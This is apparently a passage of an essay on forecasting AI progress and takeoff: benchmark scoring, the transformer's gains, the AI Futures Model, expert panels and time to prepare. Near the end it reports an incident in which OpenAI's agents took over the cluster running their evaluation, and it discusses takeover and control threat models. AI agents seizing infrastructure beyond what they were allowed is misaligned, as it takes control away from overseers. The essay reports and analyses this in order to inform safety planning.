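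The top score at the time was 0.5%. ARC Prize later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The September score used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and is the one to compare with earlier scores. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, so changing the software without changing the model raised the score by 37 percentage points.

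Meanwhile, the ECI kept rising at about its usual pace of roughly 8 points in six months. Either ARC-AGI-3 overstated the change or the ECI did not capture it.

The scoring certainly magnified the improvement. An AI system loses points when it needs more actions than a person, and the penalty is quadratic. In an example from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an attempt to build a system for these games, an AI that needs twice as many actions keeps 25% of the credit. With ten times as many, it would keep 1%. Later levels also count for more, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes another system.

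Suppose an AI system completed every level and the ratio of its actions to a person's was the same on each one. A score of 0.5% would mean that it needed 14 times as many actions as a person, 30.2% 1.8 times as many, and 62.7% 1.3 times as many. From the lowest score to the highest, its efficiency would improve 11-fold and its score would rise 125-fold. Real scores also depend on how many levels a system completes, so this only illustrates the effect of the formula.

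Completing a level can depend on crossing a threshold. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps in a row, and each generation of AI makes half as many errors as the last.

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 28% |
| 0.63% | 53% |
| 0.31% | 73% |

The error rate falls at a constant pace, but anyone who looks only at completed tasks will see almost no progress for two generations and then an apparent breakthrough. To tell whether a real jump occurred, researchers need a measure that also includes partial progress, such as the number of correct steps.

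Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this happened with earlier versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 new games private, but developers can study the 25 public ones and generate more like them.

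The ECI could err in the opposite direction. In a simple average of 40 tests, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on one test adds less than 2 points. The ECI uses a more complicated method, but it also combines many benchmarks, so an ability that few of them measure will have little effect on it.

Something like this probably happened in 2024. Several years of growth in language models had brought little progress on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019 in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to solve them. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time that showed exactly when this kind of reasoning arrived. A narrow test can therefore be better than an index at detecting a new ability, even if its score exaggerates the size of the change.

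Even an accurate index doesn't show what AI can do at a given score. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that people can often extend a steady trend by a year or two, but argues that they really want to know what happens in the world when the index reaches a certain level. AI could become able to run a research project alone during a smooth 15-point rise, and the graph wouldn't show when that happened.

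### The transformer

The transformer is the strongest candidate for a decisive insight in AI. An earlier study estimated that the algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested how much the transformer contributed to this gain, and whether the gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

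Researchers trained small transformers, removed individual improvements, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together reduced it by less than a factor of 10, partly because their benefits overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design for processing language. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and, for an early version of the transformer, 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

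They found one other improvement that depended on scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers should divide extra compute equally between larger models and more data, whereas earlier advice had favoured larger models. This change was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, and these two changes provide 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

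These figures are uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of commercial models, so the 352-fold gain is extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Researchers have also spent far less time tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

If the pattern is right, it supports Ngo's suggestion that an insight can bring a larger gain when there is more compute to use it on. If nobody had found the transformer until 2023, the first full-sized model to use it might have gained a factor of 352 at once, or about two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. In reality, the gain came gradually as models grew.

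Smooth growth in algorithmic efficiency is therefore weaker evidence against decisive insights than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with the same modern design. The series gets about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but stays exactly twice as efficient as simpler transformers. An old discovery can keep producing an exponential trend in efficiency for as long as companies add compute.

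Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of a method that does worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Small trials would then give no warning of a jump. They would also give companies little reason to try the method in an expensive training run, so it might go unused for years.

### Training models to reason

The other strong candidate is the training behind reasoning models. Researchers discovered in 2022 that language models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained specifically to do this and did much better still.

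Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models cost more to run. That gain equals about one year of recent progress. If the change also caused the ECI's acceleration in 2024, it would fit the pattern of the superconductors.

Other groups besides OpenAI also made progress on unfamiliar puzzles that year. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through simple programs. In the 2024 competition, the best entry scored 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a model while it works on a new problem. Researchers had found more than one way to make models adapt, so it is less likely that the progress depended on a single idea.

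Rivals copied all the main discoveries quickly. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model, released a year later. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

| Discovery | Estimated gain | Equivalent time at the recent pace | When rivals followed |
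|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 77-fold at the scale of 2017, 352-fold at the scale of 2023 | 1.8 to 2.5 years | About a year |
| Better balance of model size and data, 2022 | 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 | 7 months | Within a year |
| Training to reason, 2024 | About 10-fold | 1 year | About four months |

### How likely is a larger jump?

AI has had two discoveries each worth at least a factor of ten in the nine years since 2017. If they continue at that rate, the chance of another within five years is about two thirds. Two cases are a small sample, and people picked them out because they turned out to matter. Still, another gain of a factor of 10 to 100 wouldn't be surprising. It would bring human-level AI a year or two closer, and competitors would probably catch up within months unless the discoverer kept it secret.

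A jump of four orders of magnitude would be larger than any in this record, but not by a huge margin. The transformer's advantage at the scale of 2023 was about two and a half orders of magnitude, and today's largest training runs use far more compute. A discovery whose value grew with scale as the transformer's did could now provide most of that jump in a single model.

The absence of such a jump so far is only moderate evidence against a future one. Modern deep learning is about 14 years old. If the chance of a discovery that large were 20% a year, the chance of going 14 years without one would be only 4%, so a rate that high is unlikely. But at 5% a year, the chance of that is about half, and the chance of a jump in the next ten years is 40%. Fourteen years is too short a record to distinguish a 5% rate from a 1% rate, and at 1% the chance of a jump in the next ten years is about 10%.

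More years of data might not help much, because a jump to general intelligence might happen only once, and no data collected before then would include it. In 1940, a historian of explosives would have found that their power per kilogram had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT over about a thousand years. Five years later, the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT. Physicists foresaw this because they had discovered nuclear fission, and the historian's data would have given them no reason to expect it.

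## What each scenario means for a forecaster

A forecaster who expects no feedback can extend the current trend in AI progress, while one who expects gradual feedback also has to estimate how much the feedback will accelerate it. Someone who expects a single insight will learn little from trends and has to judge how close researchers are to an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Extending the trend

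To extend a trend, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. The speed is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes that acceleration to reasoning models.

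The distance is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which score corresponds to human-level AI. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how long a task AI must be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, before it can take over all of a company's programming. In April he lowered his median estimate from a three-year task to a one-year task because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months, so this judgement alone brought his forecast forward by about six months.

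If the rate is constant, people get years of warning, and moderate errors in either number make the forecast only moderately wrong. The method fails badly when the rate changes, as the history of Bio Anchors shows. Revenue is an extreme case. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If it only doubled every year, reaching that level would take more than 12 years. Every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, so the forecast depends mostly on when one expects AI revenue to do the same.

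### Following the bend

With gradual feedback, extrapolating in a straight line gives dates that are too late. The table uses the illustration from the first section, in which AI crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude in about 16 months. At each date, a forecaster measures the past year's progress and assumes that rate will continue. Before the start, AI was improving by one order of magnitude a year.

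| Time since the start | Forecast of the time left | Actual time left | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 48 months | 16 months | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 36 months | 10 months | 3.6 |
| 12 months | 16 months | 4.2 months | 3.8 |
| 15 months | 5.0 months | 1.2 months | 4.1 |

The error shrinks in months but grows as a proportion of the time left. At 12 months, a government that needs half a year to prepare would think it had plenty of time when it was already too late. Forecasters who never update the original line do even worse.

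Forecasters can reduce the error by measuring progress over shorter periods, but then a single unusual model can distort the forecast. They can also model the feedback directly, as Davidson did. They may then predict a sharp acceleration that never happens, because small changes in the assumed strength of the feedback can move the predicted date by years.

### Waiting for an insight

If a single insight has a constant 10% chance each year, as in the first section, the median wait is still 6.6 years after five years without a discovery. But nobody knows the yearly chance, and a forecaster can learn about it from uneventful years. Suppose a forecaster thinks 20% and 2% are equally likely, for an average of 11%. After five years without a discovery, the forecaster should put only a 27% chance on the higher figure, and the average falls to about 7%. This lower yearly chance makes the forecast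 later, even though every graph of AI progress looks the same as before.

Any warning would have to come from watching the research itself. RAND's Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring many different indicators at high frequency, with systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. *AI #197* reports one possible indicator. Late in 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. A much better learning method might show up in those figures before the company had a finished product. But outsiders would see it only if the company kept publishing them, and a new kind of AI that didn't start by predicting text might not show up at all.

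### When the scenarios combine

AI that speeds up research should also help researchers find a missing insight sooner. If they have a 10% chance of finding it in a year at normal speed, doubling their speed raises the chance to 19% (1 − 0.9²), because they do two normal years of research in one.

| Research speed | Chance of the insight within a year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 years |
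| 1.3 | 13% | 5.1 years |
| 2 | 19% | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 34% | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 65% | 8 months |

This assumes that AI is as useful for finding new ideas as for improving existing methods, but it may be much less useful for finding new ideas. An AI system that makes programmers faster might help a company train larger language models without bringing anyone closer to Byrnes's brain-like algorithm. Success with language models could even delay the search for that algorithm by drawing researchers away from other approaches.

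Even if existing methods can cross the gap on their own, an insight could come first. If each order of magnitude of ordinary progress comes with a 10% chance of the insight, the chance that it arrives before AI has crossed all four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Feedback doesn't change this total, because AI speeds up ordinary progress and the search for the insight equally. But it shortens four years of searching to 16 months, and slightly more than half of the chance falls in the last four months. A jump is therefore most likely when AI is already improving fastest, and people at the time might have trouble telling whether an insight or feedback caused it.

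### Updating on a year of fast progress

Forecasters who aren't sure which scenario is right can give each one a probability and update on new evidence with Bayes' rule. They multiply each scenario's prior probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that scenario is true. Then they divide each result by the sum of all three, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

As an illustration, suppose the evidence is a year in which AI progress doubles. All the priors and likelihoods here are invented.

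| | Prior | Likelihood of a doubled year | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8% |
| Gradual feedback | 50% | 0.5 | 0.250 | 77% |
| Single insight | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | 15% |

The likelihood for the single insight is the hardest to choose. In Alexander's drawing, the curve before the insight is the same as with no feedback, which suggests 0.1. But someone can expect a sudden jump and also think that AI is speeding up ordinary research in the meantime, which suggests 0.5. The choice makes a large difference:

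| Likelihood for single insight | No feedback | Gradual feedback | Single insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 77% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 63% | 31% |

At 0.05, the year of fast progress nearly rules out the single-insight scenario, but at 0.5 it makes that scenario more likely than before.

In 2023, Byrnes told Christiano that his belief in a fast takeoff didn't imply anything about how much money language models would earn, just as the conservation of energy doesn't imply anything about the half-life of tritium. He would predict revenue from other things, such as what the models could do and how large the markets were. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff can happen only if earlier AI hasn't already transformed the world. So the growing impact of language models has to count against a fast takeoff at some point, even if the whole update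 comes as their impact rises from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

I think the single-insight scenario is compatible with almost any amount of progress today, so one year of fast progress should barely count against it. But the scenario rules out a world in which language models already do most human work, and every step towards that world leaves less for a sudden jump to change.

The evidence is also uncertain, because METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled covers only one company and has a wide range. A forecaster who is 80% sure that progress doubled should give 80% weight to the results above and 20% to those for a year in which it didn't. With the original likelihoods, this gives 13%, 69% and 18%. A forecaster who is only 50% sure gets 21%, 57% and 23%, close to the starting probabilities.

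A forecaster combines the scenarios to get a date. In the first section's illustration, the gap takes four years with no feedback and 1.35 years with gradual feedback, while the insight has a 10% chance each year. The chance of human-level AI within two years is 55% with the original priors and 80% after the update. A single average date would hide the 9% chance that it hasn't arrived after five years, which is possible only in the single-insight scenario.

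### The search for a bet

Forecasters could choose likelihoods more easily if people on each side had stated theirs in advance. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to do this in 2021. Christiano offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology, but Yudkowsky had trouble finding one. In Yudkowsky's view, life goes on as usual until the world ends suddenly, while in Christiano's, smooth growth leads to a gradual end. Both men would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines, so their predictions would often match.

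Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky must disagree on some predictions. Someone who believes that technologies often jump should give higher odds to surprises on many particular graphs, and Christiano could then win by repeatedly giving lower odds. He imagined eight possible surprises, to each of which he gave 4% and Yudkowsky 12%. If none of them happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by two to one, so even eight settled questions would move an undecided observer only from 50% to about 67% confidence in his view. If exactly one happened, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.6 to one.

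Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement, over whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano first said less than 4% and later about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

The gold medal favours Yudkowsky by two to one, since he gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. It gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that AI will surprise people who extrapolate from current systems, but it is weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had said a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy. In addition, the systems that won it were language models trained to reason, which came from the kind of steady, heavily funded research that Christiano expects to matter most.

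### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed current forecast that assumes gradual feedback. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides takeoff into three stages:

1. AI takes over programming. The stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. To date this, the model extends METR's time horizon and adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling gets easier.
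2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes all human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Once AI writes all the code, further gains come mainly from better research taste, because chips for experiments are scarce. Progress keeps accelerating if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI needs many more chips to reach superintelligence.

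In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three. The model gave 26% and 43%, and he raised both because it leaves out AI's help with making chips and with the rest of the economy.

The December model put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model, mainly because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. In April they moved back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

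In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that the time horizon had huge weaknesses as a starting point, since no particular horizon clearly corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extend that trend. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumed the remainder doubles at regular intervals. A speed-up of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

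METR's assessment of Anthropic shocked the forecasters. It implies that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large in November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland saying that his median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

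They used several methods to get there.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Does progress speed up further? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | Only through the growing help |
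| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 | Yes |

Three of the five methods include no further acceleration, and two of those give dates in 2027. The short timeline can therefore hold without future feedback, as long as AI keeps improving as fast as it has recently and the forecasters are right about what a superhuman researcher requires. Adding feedback to the estimate based on research taste brings the date forward by only five to seven months. Feedback would matter far more after that date, when AI would be doing all the research.

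The February date is the least convincing. The forecasters got it by keeping only the rare simulations that matched METR's figure. If the model's structure is wrong, those simulations matched because their errors happened to produce the right speed-up, and there is no reason to trust their later predictions. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates got later. They say their analysis of what went wrong with the model is highly preliminary.

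Nearly all the new evidence comes from Anthropic, so agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks. If AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the speed-up from AI is closer to 1.3x, which would have been much less surprising.

Naam had already argued that benchmarks make AI look better at research than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he also disputes the trends. He reports that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts predicted. This is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research than about what AI can do unsupervised, because AI could still speed up research by doing many short tasks.

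The group's record is mixed but better than most. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast that Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing AI 2027* as a basically reasonable history of the next four years, despite errors such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The group's later scenario, *AI 2027*, put an intelligence explosion in 2027. When the forecasters graded its predictions for 2025, they found events moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, judging mostly by measures such as benchmarks and data centres. AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. By November 2026 they calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Since it went from far behind to ahead in less than a year, the speed-up is either growing extremely quickly or very hard to measure, and probably both.

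What happens by the end of 2027 won't settle the matter either. *AI #194* warns that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see half of all events happen later than the median. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 and another gives 20%. If it doesn't arrive, the first will have given that outcome a 40% chance and the second 80%, so the evidence favours the second by two to one. The first forecaster should lose some credibility, but not all of it. If companies slow down on purpose, the forecast won't have been tested, because the group assumed that they wouldn't.

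### Expert panels

Panels of experts usually give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the year before. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, even allowing for slow adoption, and rewording the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

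The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same questions of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting other subjects. In its June 2026 update, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts gave an 80% chance of it arriving before 2100, which implies a chance of roughly 40% that it arrives by 2050. The definition is demanding, since AI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

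The panels can give dates without choosing a scenario, but their dates don't fit a simple extension of current trends. At the recent pace, effective compute would grow by about 24 orders of magnitude between 2026 and 2050. An expert who answers 2050 must expect growth to slow dramatically or think that current methods lack something. A constant 3% chance each year of finding a missing insight would give a median date close to 2050.

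Superforecasters and AI experts have a poor record on AI so far. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks. The institute says that the median expert in its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

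These errors show that the panels tend to underestimate near-term progress. They could still be right about 2050, because benchmarks are narrower than jobs, and AI could beat every benchmark forecast and still take decades to do everything a professional does. I would therefore give the panels little weight on what AI will do in the next two years and somewhat more on whether unfamiliar obstacles will appear afterwards. Nobody can check their judgement about those obstacles yet because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has almost no long-range forecasts whose target dates have passed.

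### How much time there would be to prepare

With a constant rate of progress, governments can watch AI approach, try out rules and correct their mistakes. Gradual feedback leaves less time, but companies can still study how weaker systems fail, and legislators can respond to harm that has already happened. After a sudden jump, people would have to rely on what they had already prepared, such as secure data centres, tested methods for controlling AI, and agreements already in force.

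Sarma and colleagues propose deciding in advance which observations should make governments reconsider their plans. Two of their examples are AI that completes multi-week software projects without help and AI that does more than half of AI research. This approach would work well if AI progressed at a constant rate, but in the single-insight scenario, governments might not see any of these signs before the jump.

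With gradual feedback, a trigger has to go off early. In the first section's illustration, a trigger halfway across the gap leaves about three months, compared with two years without feedback. If governments need a year to act, the trigger has to go off when AI has crossed only a tenth of the gap and makes research only about 1.3 times as fast. Measuring the speed-up also takes time. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, with the company's help.

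A fast gradual takeoff may leave little more time than a sudden one, as Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, now argues himself. He gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nothing slows AI down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He worries that AI companies' security is too weak for them to stop safely in the middle of a takeoff. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for testing, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it.

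For this reason, Christiano argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) for slowing down now, until companies and governments have the security and oversight needed to stop later. He doesn't expect the pace to drop by itself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years.

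Gradual progress still has one advantage even when it is fast, which is that smaller failures can come first. Christiano thinks the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took over the cluster running their evaluation, followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't treat people as obstacles. Researchers can learn from such an incident, and policymakers can point to it when asking for stricter rules. A jump from far below human level might not provide an example like this.

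Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or works only if everything happens in 2027. Better security avoids both problems because it would be useful in any of the three scenarios. The usefulness of a pause that companies could sustain for only six months would depend much more on timing.
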